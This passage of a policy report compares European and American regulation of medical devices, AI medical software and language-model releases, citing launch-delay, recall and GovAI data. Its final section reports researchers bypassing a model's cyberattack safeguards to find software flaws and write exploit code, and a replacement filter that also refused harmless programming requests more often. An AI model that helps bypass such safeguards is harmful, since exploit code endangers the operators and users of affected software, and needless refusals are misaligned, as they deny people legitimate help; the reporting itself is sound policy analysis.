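Until then, it is reasonable to believe that launches have shifted towards America, because surveys by different organisations agree on the direction and the Commission, which proposed the MDR, accepts that there has been such a shift. Its size is much less certain. More companies may well have changed their stated preferences than have changed where they launch.

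### Strict, slow or unpredictable

Most companies that turned away from Europe went to the FDA instead, even though its demands had previously delayed their American launches. The simple explanation that companies seek the weakest regulator can't account for this, but a more careful version explains part of it.

For many devices, the FDA is not especially strict. Before the MDR, 510(k) devices typically launched in America one month later than in Europe, and devices that needed a new PMA launched three years later. Suppose the MDR added a year to European approval and the FDA changed nothing. The 510(k) devices would launch in America 11 months earlier than in Europe, but the PMA devices would still launch in Europe two years earlier than in America. A company that launches a 510(k) device in America first may therefore be choosing the lighter review. If companies are also launching PMA devices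 in America first, lighter review is a poor explanation. The surveys do not separate 510(k) devices from PMA devices.

The other part of the explanation is that strictness differs from cost, delay and unpredictability. A review is strict if a company has to prove a lot to pass. It is unpredictable if the company cannot tell beforehand what proof will be enough, how long the decision will take or what it will cost. For example, two reviews might require the same evidence and take 18 months on average, but one always takes 18 months while the other takes either 12 or 24, with equal chances. A large company with many products might not care which it faces, but a start-up with enough money for 20 months would survive the first and have a 50% chance of going bankrupt during the second.

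Companies often complained about unpredictability. MedTech Europe (2023) blamed the move away from Europe on uncertainty about time, cost and changes to the rules. In the association's 2024 survey, half of the device makers reported that at least one certificate had failed or been significantly late because a notified body challenged the clinical evaluation. The most common obstacle was not knowing what evidence the notified body expected. When asked what would help most with the move to the MDR, 28 of 96 respondents wanted clear requirements that were the same at every notified body, and 27 wanted predictable timelines.

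Much of the delay also came from waiting rather than from examining devices. Certifying a manufacturer's quality system took 19.5 months on average, and the review itself took 49% of that time. The rest passed before the review began or while the company waited for its certificate. Europe had also created a queue by requiring new certificates for old products when too few notified bodies had been designated under the new rules. By October 2025, notified bodies had received 33,107 applications and issued 17,507 certificates, according to the Austrian institute. Among the manufacturers it surveyed, only 9% of applications covered new devices. Companies with new devices therefore had to compete for reviewers with companies whose products had been on sale for years.

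Notified bodies partly blame manufacturers for delays. In a survey that the Commission cites, 71% of them said that more than half of the clinical and performance reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. The Commission found that manufacturers and notified bodies each accounted for about half of the certification time. It also found that a shortage of notified bodies was no longer a main concern for medical devices, so some of the delay may have been temporary.

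The MDR was one of several reasons to launch in America first. America had also become more attractive. In the survey by UCLA Biodesign, 79% of respondents agreed that the FDA was responding effectively to advances in medical technology. Johnson and colleagues also mention Brexit, which shrank the EU market, and pressure on European prices. Of the 73 chief executives and heads of regulation they asked about barriers to innovation, 55 named payment by insurers and health systems, more than named any other barrier.

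A government that loses launches because its review is unpredictable can publish its evidence requirements, set deadlines and hire more reviewers without accepting weaker evidence. If it loses them because the review is strict, it has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the wait.

### The pressure to relax the rules

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the MDR, arguing that weaknesses in the rules were reducing the availability of devices, harming European manufacturers and hindering innovation (European Commission, 2025). According to Arnold & Porter's summary, some changes would make review more predictable through earlier scientific advice, structured talks with notified bodies and a procedure for settling disputes. Others would reduce what a manufacturer has to prove before launch. Companies could again use competitors' data without a contract, some software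 would move to a lower risk class, and breakthrough devices could get a certificate with less clinical data if their makers collected more afterwards. The stent market suggests that accepting less data before certification will work only if someone collects and publishes the later data.

A separate draft regulation would give notified bodies 30 days to review an application, 120 days to audit a quality system, 90 days to verify a product and 15 days to issue a certificate. If the steps run one after another, that adds up to 255 days, or about eight and a half months, not counting permitted interruptions. The Commission found that most combined certificates for a quality system and a product took 13 to 24 months. In February 2026 notified bodies were pressing for changes to the deadlines.

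The amendments to the MDR have wide political support. The EU's health ministers have agreed on a common position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*), and the European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026), after which Parliament and ministers still have to agree on a final text.

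The main objections concern safety. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' position would leave gaps by reducing independent checks. Some of those organisations earn money from the checks. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) has no such interest and also insists that simpler rules must not compromise patient safety.

Lost launches probably contributed to the proposal, but the fear of shortages seems to have mattered more. The EU had already extended the deadlines for older devices to keep them available. The Commission's evaluation also discusses at length orphan devices, which treat rare conditions and earn too little to cover the cost of a new certificate. In MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, 29% of orphan device makers planned to bring none of these devices under the MDR.

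Lawmakers are also acting before anyone can measure what the stricter rules achieved. Reports of serious incidents with devices rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, but the Commission cannot tell whether devices became less safe or manufacturers got better at reporting. Most devices on the market still date from the old system, and a fault in a new implant may take years to appear. Companies, by contrast, could report higher costs and cancelled launches within a year or two.

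## Medical devices that contain AI

Hospitals have used AI for years to read X-rays, brain scans and heart traces. European and American law both treat this software as a medical device, so the AI developers who make it must meet legal requirements before they can sell it in either place. Of all medical device launches, theirs are therefore the most relevant to whether AI developers launch where safety review is lighter.

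### Europe first, by about five months

Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA*, compared devices based on machine learning that entered the American and European markets between January 2015 and March 2020. They found 222 in the United States and 240 in Europe. Of the 124 that reached both markets, 80 came to Europe first and 44 to the United States. For the 116 of these that went through 510(k) clearance, the European CE mark came a median of 137 days before the American decision. The gap was 166 days after adjusting for the maker's country and size, the medical field and whether doctors or patients used the device.

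In the 2016 recall cohort, 510(k) devices typically reached America only one month after Europe. AI devices also went through 510(k) but had a longer lag, which may be due to Europe's lowest risk class. Of the 240 European devices, 85 were in Class I, which manufacturers certified themselves. A company could start selling such software in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing its application, so the American launch would come later by roughly the length of that review. In a sample of 691 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2024, BCG found a median clearance time of 133 days.

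The match between 133 and 137 days may be partly coincidence. More than half of the European devices needed a notified body, and Muehlematter and colleagues adjusted for the American pathway but not for the European risk class. Still, a gap of this size suggests that companies were mostly waiting for a decision. The three-year lag for new PMA devices, by contrast, came largely from gathering evidence. Only three of the shared AI devices needed PMA. They reached America a median of 18 days before Europe, but three are too few to support a firm conclusion.

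Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that less rigorous evaluation in Europe may be one reason for the order, but they call for more research before anyone draws conclusions. Their list of European devices is incomplete. Europe had no public register, so they searched national databases, news articles and company websites, and left out devices whose CE date they could not establish.

Many devices were approved in only one market, 98 in the United States and 116 in Europe, so they had no launch order. Large companies made 31% of the devices sold in both markets but less than a tenth of the others. A small company may lack the staff for two applications, and its choice of market may then depend as much on where its founders live as on the rules.

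### After Europe tightened its rules

The MDR closed most of the self-certification route. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (Hillis, Visser and colleagues, 2024) explains that under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs a diagnosis or a treatment decision normally belongs in Class IIa or higher. A notified body therefore has to examine it. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* counts 222 products in a European register, of which 58 were in Class I under the old rules and only one under the new. By 2022, Wellnhofer was already describing the 2015–2020 comparison as no longer current in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*.

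Launches of radiology AI products in Europe seem to have fallen sharply. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted 44 new products with the CE mark in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Hillis and colleagues report that the FDA cleared 126 radiology AI devices in the twelve months to July 2022, although that figure includes new versions of old products. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the European fall to both a crowded market and the MDR. Companies may also have hurried to certify products before the MDR took effect in May 2021, and some products from 2022 may not have reached the register by March 2023, when the count ended.

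The products that remained had more evidence behind them. The share of European radiology AI products with at least one peer-reviewed study rose from 36% in 2020 to 66% in 2023. Much of that rise came from older products, which researchers had had more time to study. But the published percentages imply that about half of the products added since 2020 also had a study, a higher share than in the whole market in 2020.

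Nobody seems to have repeated the transatlantic comparison of launch dates for AI devices introduced since 2021. The newest study of launch order, *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026), matched 71 Australian listings with American ones. Of these, 56 had appeared in America first, even though Australia lets makers of its lowest-risk devices certify themselves.

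Market size is one likely reason, since even Australian manufacturers had 25 listings in the United States and only 12 at home. The Australian regulator can also accept evidence of American or European approval, so it is convenient to apply there second. Rowe and colleagues warn that a company may list a device long before any hospital can buy it, so a listing date should not be read as a launch date.

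Evidence from individual medical fields is mixed. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which covers software that detects bleeding in the brain, concludes that makers are turning to the United States, which it describes as less stringent and more willing to pay for AI. It bases this partly on the companies' silence about new European certificates, which is weak evidence. In eye imaging, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found more products in the EU (35) than in Australia (8) or the United States (3), but only the FDA had published details of the trials behind its approvals.

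### One algorithm, two products

Regulators in two markets can approve different functions for a product with the same name. Hillis and colleagues give the example of three programs that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. In Europe, Annalise.ai's program detected 124 types of abnormality, Lunit's detected 10 and Qure.ai's detected 15. The FDA had cleared the same algorithms for 5, 2 and 1, respectively.

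The American versions of the Annalise and Lunit programs also did less with each finding. In Europe, Lunit's program draws a heat map over the X-ray to mark suspected fluid around the lung. In the United States, it only flags the scan so that a radiologist reads it sooner, which is known as triage.

The difference comes from how each system defines a device. In Europe, the manufacturer states what its software is for and supports those claims with evidence. All medical software there shares one code, and no rule sets a minimum accuracy. By 2022, the FDA had used 26 product codes for radiology AI, some with their own conditions. Because 510(k) clearance depends on similarity to an earlier program, companies have a reason to leave out features that program lacked.

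The code for Lunit's triage program requires a score above 0.95. A score of 1 means the software always ranks a scan with the finding above a scan without it, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Annalise's program scored 0.972 for spinal fractures in a test on 3,252 American cases, according to Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise*. To clear all 124 findings this way, Annalise would need enough confirmed cases of each, including the rare ones.

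Two of the three gaps have hardly changed. The 2025 clearance for Annalise.ai, now owned by Harrison.ai, still covered the same five chest findings, and a further clearance in March 2026 covers signs of stroke on brain scans, according to Innolitics. Lunit's newer European version detects 12 findings (DI Europe, *Lunit INSIGHT CXR4 Gains CE-MDR Certification, Expands AI Capabilities for Chest Imaging*) and can also mark X-rays as probably normal (Lunit, 2025). Lunit's only US chest X-ray clearance dates from November 2021, according to *Lunit, Inc*, a list drawn from FDA data.

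Qure.ai has narrowed the gap between its US and European clearances. In February 2026 it announced FDA clearance for a program that marks suspicious areas in six categories, including the lungs, the bones, and the heart and its surroundings. The company tested the program both on its own and with doctors using it. *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026) gives the company's total as 26 cleared uses in the United States, across X-rays and CT scans, compared with more than 65 in Europe. The FDA will therefore clear broader software that shows doctors where to look, if the manufacturer provides the evidence.

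Comparing approval dates would make Annalise's program look like a staggered launch. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* dates its entry into the European market to October 2020, and the company's announcement, *annalise.ai Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance for Additional CXR Findings*, dates its first American clearance to February 2022. That 16-month delay doesn't account for the 119 findings still missing in the United States.

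This looks like a response to safety review, because the company has already built the 124-finding version and would have little reason to hold most of it back if the FDA required no more than Europe does. Fear of American malpractice suits might still lead it to keep some findings switched off. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR* (2024) lists the European version as certified under the MDR, which replaced Europe's older rules. Europe can therefore be the harder market to enter and still allow a product to do more once it is approved.

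It is unclear whether European or American patients are better off. A radiologist in Munich can use the software to check for many conditions that the American version doesn't cover, but may also get more false alarms. Few studies could settle this. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only 3 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. In Europe, 31% of radiology AI products had a published study of clinical decisions, patient outcomes or costs by 2023.

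Harrison.ai has also tried to change the American rules by asking the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. It called the current pathways "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business's *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing uneven performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also rejected the idea that one clearance proves a company competent to develop the next device. Many radiology AI devices were already passing 510(k) review, and the FDA cleared at least 255 that way in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

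Harrison.ai's newest model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, will be harder for both regulators to review. It compares a scan with earlier ones and drafts a full written report, so its possible outputs can't be reduced to a list of findings. The company is seeking clearance in the United States and the EU and meanwhile offers the model online for research, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model*.

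### Recalls and thin evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices on the American market with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. The share of recall events that came within a year of clearance was 43%, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general, though only 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall in that first year.

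Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that had reported validation. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be. The validation data came from each device's FDA summary, so a device that was tested would count as unvalidated if its summary didn't mention the tests.

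Recalls were more strongly associated with the manufacturer being publicly traded than with missing validation. Public companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. But a company with thousands of hospital customers is also more likely to hear about a fault and to have a department that handles recalls.

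A later study found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, 2.6% for those with one and 7.2% for those whose public documents were unclear on this. Both teams started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so their samples largely overlap and the second study is not independent confirmation of the first.

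Most of this threefold gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. The hazard ratio for devices with missing study information was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. They still describe missing information as a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard ratio was above 1.

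Hardware made a much larger difference. Among products that combined software with a physical device, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so part of their figure of 2.8 may reflect hardware faults rather than limited evidence. Ren and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of poor testing by also adjusting for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, that adjustment removes some of the effect.

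### What a test of launch order would need

The same regulator had cleared all the devices in these two studies. The studies can therefore link limited evidence to recalls, but they do not test whether launching first under lighter rules leads to more recalls. They treat a program that was on sale in Germany for a year before its American clearance the same as one that launched first in the United States.

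As with other devices, a proper test would follow every product from its first sale in either market and adjust for how much doctors used it. For AI, it would also need to record which functions were switched on in each market and what evidence was available at the time. Ren and colleagues have done part of this by matching the American devices with safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found at least one notice for 39 of the devices. The main gaps are European launch dates and devices sold only in Europe. Registrations in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, should gradually help fill both.

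The sample would also have to be large. At a recall rate of 5%, the 124 devices that Muehlematter and colleagues found in both markets would have about six recalls, roughly four among the Europe-first devices and two among the others. A study would need about 430 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the recall rate from 5% to 10%.

Even a large study could miss many faults, because a company can often repair software without a recall. If a heart monitor has a faulty sensor, the maker has to contact hospitals and replace it. If a program on the maker's own servers misses small lung tumours, the maker can install a better version overnight and describe it as an improvement. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that were not labelled as recalls. The low recall rate of stand-alone software may therefore partly reflect how easy the software is to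 fix.

This could also distort a comparison between Europe and America. In the United States, a company normally needs new authorisation for an update that changes a device's performance, according to *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health*. An update is exempt if it is covered by a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees beforehand to certain kinds of change. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, and Qure.ai's new chest X-ray program has one. Under the MDR, which has no such plans, the test is whether a change is substantial. The same update could therefore leave a public record in only one of the two markets.

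Launching first in Europe adds to the problem, because American recall data don't include errors that a company corrected before its American launch. To find those errors, researchers would need each product's version history, including which updates corrected errors that could have harmed patients. Neither the FDA's list of AI devices nor the European registers used in these studies include that history.

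## When language models reached Europe and Britain

Unlike AI software for hospitals, general-purpose language models have never needed official safety clearance in the United States, Britain or the EU, but American companies still released some of them late in Europe or not at all. GovAI looked for such cases among 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 by comparing when each model was released in the EU and Britain with its American release.

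### Most models arrived without delay

The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26). These add up to roughly the 68 cases that GovAI reports, so a model delayed or withheld in both markets apparently counts as two cases. Counting the 68 as separate models would give a share of 18%, well above the figure for either market. Almost nine in ten releases reached the EU at the same time as the United States.

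Meta had the highest rates, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU and 15% in Britain. This raises the four companies' average. If Meta made a quarter of all the releases, for example, it would account for about 24 of the 41 EU cases, and the rate for the other three companies would be 6%.

These percentages count a small experimental model the same as a flagship, and a three-week delay the same as a permanent absence. GovAI also checked how often Europeans had to wait for the best model available, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one ranking. Britain never had to wait for the top model, while the EU waited once, for 71 days, and only for the web version of Claude 3 Opus.

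Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests this happened because the companies had turned from research groups into businesses with compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models. The average also depends heavily on Meta, so it would fall in any year when Meta released few models, even if nothing else changed.

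In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. At their average pace over the whole period, they would release about 20 models in five months. If each had an independent 11% chance of missing its EU date, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that none would miss it. The companies now release models faster than that average, so luck is a less likely explanation, but five months is a short time on which to base a conclusion that the problem is over.

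### How GovAI assigned the causes

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely primary cause of each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, which leaves three in neither group. A case can have more than one cause. For example, a company might lack the chips to serve Europe while also answering a privacy regulator's questions, and whoever classifies that delay has to decide which problem mattered more.

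Companies may also have blamed regulators for delays they caused themselves. But even if 20 of the 56 regulatory cases were misclassified, regulation would still be the main cause in more than half of the 68 cases.

The type of model affected gives some support to GovAI's narrower conclusion that data protection was the main regulatory barrier. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than those that handle only text. Privacy law would explain this difference, because photographs and recordings contain faces and voices that can identify people. Fear of safety review would explain it less well, because a text-only model can also help someone write malicious software or plan an attack.

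The EU had about 15 more cases than Britain, although their privacy laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply to training and using language models. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after Irish and British regulators raised concerns. It announced that September that it would go ahead in Britain, but it did not begin in the EU until May 2025.

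Delays became rarer as the AI Act's duties approached and then took effect in August 2025. If the Act explained some of those 15 extra cases, delays should have become more common.

The study can't show what would have happened without the GDPR. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018 and the data start in June, so there is no earlier period to compare.

### Four launches compared

The table shows four well-known delays. The last column gives the best clue to their causes, because it shows what the company offered people in the EU while it delayed something else.

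| Product | United States | Britain | EU | Available in the EU in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | Same day | 13 July 2023 | No version of Bard |
| Claude 3 Opus on the web | 4 March 2024 | Same day | 14 May 2024 | The same model, for software developers |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 September 2024 | Same day | Withheld from developers | Text-only Llama models |
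| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | Same day, in American English | 31 March 2025 | The same features on a Mac |

A privacy regulator can delay a chatbot's launch even when the law requires no licence, as happened with Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). In June 2023, as Google prepared to launch Bard in the EU, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch and gave users more information and more control over their data before releasing Bard there in July. The delay worked much like premarket review, but the regulator was asking about personal data rather than whether the chatbot was dangerous.

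### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus through a website, where individuals could talk to it, and through an API, which let software developers connect their own programs to it. Developers in the EU got access on the same day as those in the United States, but the website stayed closed to people in the EU for another 71 days.

A rule about dangerous capabilities would have been a reason to hold back both the API and the website, because a programmer in Berlin could send the model any question through the API that a user in Boston could type into the website. Anthropic's relationship with the people using the model differed between the two. On the website, Anthropic dealt directly with individuals and stored their conversations, so it was responsible for that data under the GDPR. A business that builds on the API takes on much of that responsibility for its own customers.

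This makes privacy law the most likely cause, but other explanations are possible. A consumer product also needs customer support, payment systems and terms of service for 27 countries, and a young company might not have had these ready. The AI Act is an unlikely explanation because it did not enter into force until August 2024.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models so other companies can run and adapt them. In July 2024 it announced it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, specifically over the use of Europeans' data for training under the GDPR. It still planned to release the models in Britain.

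The vision models came out that September under a licence that gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. People in the EU could still use products that contained the models, but a start-up in Madrid could not lawfully build one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, every model in the family could process images, so the licence did not allow developers in the EU to build with any of them.

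Meta's choice of which models to withhold from the EU is good evidence that the AI Act's safety duties were not its main concern. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B there, a text-only model whose training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The larger of the two vision models it withheld was built on a model that took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, which is below that level.

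Meta's chatbot also reached the EU late, in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, and at first offered only text. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that a Meta vice president said European regulation could also slow the launch of safety tools. Meta had been testing facial recognition to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces. Privacy rules can therefore delay products that protect people as well as those that might harm them.

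### Apple's AI features

In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for writing, pictures and notifications, to European iPhones that year. It cited the Digital Markets Act and argued that making iPhone functions work with rivals' products could compromise its users' privacy and security. Apple released the first features in the US in October and on iPhones in the EU five months later.

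In October 2024, people in the EU became able to use Apple Intelligence on a Mac set to American English, but not on an iPhone. The company, the features, the privacy law and the AI Act were the same for both devices, but the competition rules differed. The European Commission had applied the Digital Markets Act's strictest duties to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems, but not to the Mac's. A lack of support for European languages can't explain the difference, because iPhone owners in the EU could not get the features even in English.

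GovAI's dataset covers language models from four other companies, so it includes neither Apple nor these features. That may be one reason GovAI found no strong evidence that laws other than data protection caused delays. Competition law affects how a company builds AI into a phone or a search engine more than it affects the model itself, so a list of model releases tends to miss its effects.

### Were the delays a form of pressure?

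Some European policymakers doubted the companies' explanations. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an open admission that the features would shut out competitors. Others suspected that companies held products back to turn European customers against the rules.

The companies used the delays to press for changes in European regulation. In September 2024, days before Meta released the vision models, its chief executive and the heads of several European companies published an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on multimodal AI unless regulators gave clearer decisions on data. The models' licence most affected European software developers, who are more likely than ordinary users to complain to their governments. A year later, Apple held back live translation through its earphones in the EU and called for the repeal of the Digital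 Markets Act.

A company with a real legal problem can also use it publicly to press for weaker rules. The end of Apple's delay helps to tell these motives apart. In March 2025, the Commission issued detailed orders on how Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' devices. Less than two weeks later, Apple Intelligence arrived in the EU, on a schedule Apple had announced the previous autumn. If Apple had been holding out for weaker rules, it should have waited until it got them, and if it meant the delay as pressure, the pressure didn't work. Either Apple found a way to comply or it had overestimated the danger.

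Withholding a model from Europe also costs some companies less than others. Anthropic lost subscription fees each day its website stayed closed to Europeans. Meta gives its Llama models away, so excluding the EU cost it little revenue. This could explain why Meta had the highest rate of delays, whether or not its legal worries were serious. But Meta also holds more personal data than most AI developers and was fined €1.2 billion under the GDPR in 2023, so it had good reason to be careful.

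Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that GovAI researcher John Lidiard advises policymakers to consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. That is reasonable advice as long as regulators don't assume the law caused every announced delay. If they relax a rule each time a company postpones a product, companies will postpone more often.

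### There was little safety review to avoid

These delays had different causes from the delays in medical devices. High-risk devices reached Americans late because the FDA required clinical evidence, and the lag nearly disappeared where it didn't require any. Companies released AI models late in Europe mainly because of rules on personal data, and delayed some phone features there because of competition rules. Even if every government had agreed in 2020 on the same tests for dangerous capabilities, companies would probably still have delayed most of the models in GovAI's 56 regulatory cases.

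This does not mean that AI developers are indifferent to safety review, because they had hardly any to avoid. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act delayed releases, but we would expect that even if the Act were going to cause many delays later. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers.

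This comparison excludes China, the one large market where a public chatbot needs approval. None of the four companies offers its own chatbot in mainland China, but censorship and American policy are enough to explain that.

Commentators have sometimes blamed the AI Act for delays. Taylor Wessing matched three companies' delays in 2024 with the laws people cited to explain them: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the GDPR for Meta and the AI Act for OpenAI. None of the AI Act's duties applied until February 2025, so at most OpenAI was preparing for future rules. That could be a real reason for caution, but it is hard to distinguish from an excuse.

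A 2025 Fortune article blamed Europe's laws for the late arrival of several products, including Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora launched in the United States in December 2024 and in both the EU and Britain about twelve weeks later. Britain has no AI Act but waited just as long, which suggests another cause. Possible causes include privacy law and a shortage of the computing power needed to generate video.

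GovAI's choice of companies and baseline also limits what the study can show. All four developers are American, and companies tend to launch first where they have their staff and most of their customers. Mistral might release a model in France first for the same reason, and a Chinese developer might release its model worldwide before either Europe or America became a priority. The study also measures every delay from the American release, so the delay for the United States is always zero. If a developer postponed a launch everywhere because of something the American government did, the study would record no delay.

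### After enforcement began in August 2026

GovAI's data end two months before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. In the four months since enforcement began, no prominent case has emerged of a developer withholding a model from the EU because of the AI Act, but that is too short a time to rule out a change.

An early check on compliance suggests that some developers instead offered models in the EU without meeting its rules. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 of the training-data summaries that developers must publish and thought that about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It excluded models already on the market when the duties began, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. If this preliminary count is roughly right, about a third of the models concerned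 were on offer in the EU without the required summary.

Those developers stayed in the market without complying and risked a fine, or at least missed the deadline. Launch dates can't reveal this choice, which is rational if a company expects a small regulator to begin with a letter. It may become less attractive once the Commission has fined someone. The missing summaries concern copyright and transparency more than safety, so they are weak evidence of whether companies also skimp on testing for dangerous behaviour.

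### Models for selected customers only

In 2026 some of the most capable models did not go on general sale anywhere. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these partners could use it to repair their systems before criminals had anything similar. The early partners included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and the EU's cybersecurity agency joined later. Britain's AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS.

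OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. GovAI noted several of these restricted releases in early 2026, including GPT-5.5 Cyber, and treated them separately from its finding that no public model arrived late. A European bank that wanted to use Mythos in April was thus no worse off than an American bank outside the programme. But if the developers and most of their first partners are American, restricted releases can favour American organisations even without any rule on where to launch.

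The US government then took a larger part in choosing the partners. The executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provided for up to 30 days of government access and for developers to work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Developers could also ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The 30 days run before the restricted release, so the public can wait much longer.

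By July the US government was deciding which companies and agencies got access to frontier AI models, according to two people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies. Both accounts could be true, since a government can control who gets a model early without formally approving its release.

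### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

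Three days later, the government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's first statement had mentioned only that the model found minor, already known flaws. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

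If so, the order did little to reduce the danger, because a criminal could have used one of the other models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new models, since no developer can prevent every such bypass.

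Anthropic then trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Federal testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, which the Commerce Secretary confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned for users everywhere on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

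This resembled a medical device recall more than a premarket review. The product was already in use when someone found a fault, and the manufacturer corrected it before selling it again. Unlike most device recalls, this one changed the product in every country at once. Europeans received the stricter filter and the extra refusals because of a decision made in Washington under American export law.

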